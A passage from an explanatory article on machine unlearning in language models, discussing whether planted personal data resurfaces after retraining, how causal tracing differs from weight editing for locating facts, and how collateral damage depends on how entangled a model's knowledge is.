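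That last figure is high by design. Boglioni and colleagues then briefly retrained each model on other people's details and prompted it 200 times for each address that it should have forgotten. Many addresses returned with two of the methods, fewer with SimNPO, and the fewest with the method that targeted the right weights. The addresses that returned had evidently still been in the model. On phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, however, SimNPO held up as well as the targeted method, so precise targeting isn't always necessary.

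Planted facts may also be stored differently from natural ones. Random weights scattered through the model don't form a layer, a head or any other unit that a localisation method would target. This puts methods that edit whole layers at a disadvantage, though two of them did no better when Boglioni and colleagues counted only the weights inside the layers or modules those methods had edited. A model that learns a fact in normal training may store it more compactly, or across far more than 5 per cent of its weights.

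### Two different questions

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where a model carries a fact during a run, whereas editing shows where a change in the weights can alter the answer, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to do so.

This is plausible because the residual stream sums the layers' contributions. Suppose layer 17 contributes 5 units towards "Rome" over "Paris" and no other layer affects the choice. Ablating layer 6 would then change nothing. But editing layer 6 to contribute 9 units towards "Paris" would change the answer, even though layer 17 still contributes its 5. The edit works because the new signal passes through the later layers, and it would work at any layer that can produce such a signal.

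If this argument is right and a successful edit in the wrong layer doesn't count against a localisation, then success in the right layer can't support it either. The argument also doesn't explain why tracing was no better at predicting erasure, which ought to depend on where the fact is. The most likely explanation is that Hase and colleagues checked the output straight after the edit, when it would be the same whether the edit had removed the fact or added a signal that cancels it.

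*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) draws a related distinction between the components that look up a fact and those that later carry it to the output. Methods that trace effects on the output may favour the second group, and blocking those components can leave the fact available by another route.

The result of a useful check therefore has to depend on the location. Researchers can retrain the model to see whether the fact returns, or measure what else the edit damages, though that damage also depends on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the removal methods the same and varied only the model. With all three methods tested, models whose knowledge was more separate lost less of what they were meant to retain. Collateral damage can thus mean either that a researcher edited the wrong weights or that the right weights also held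 other knowledge.
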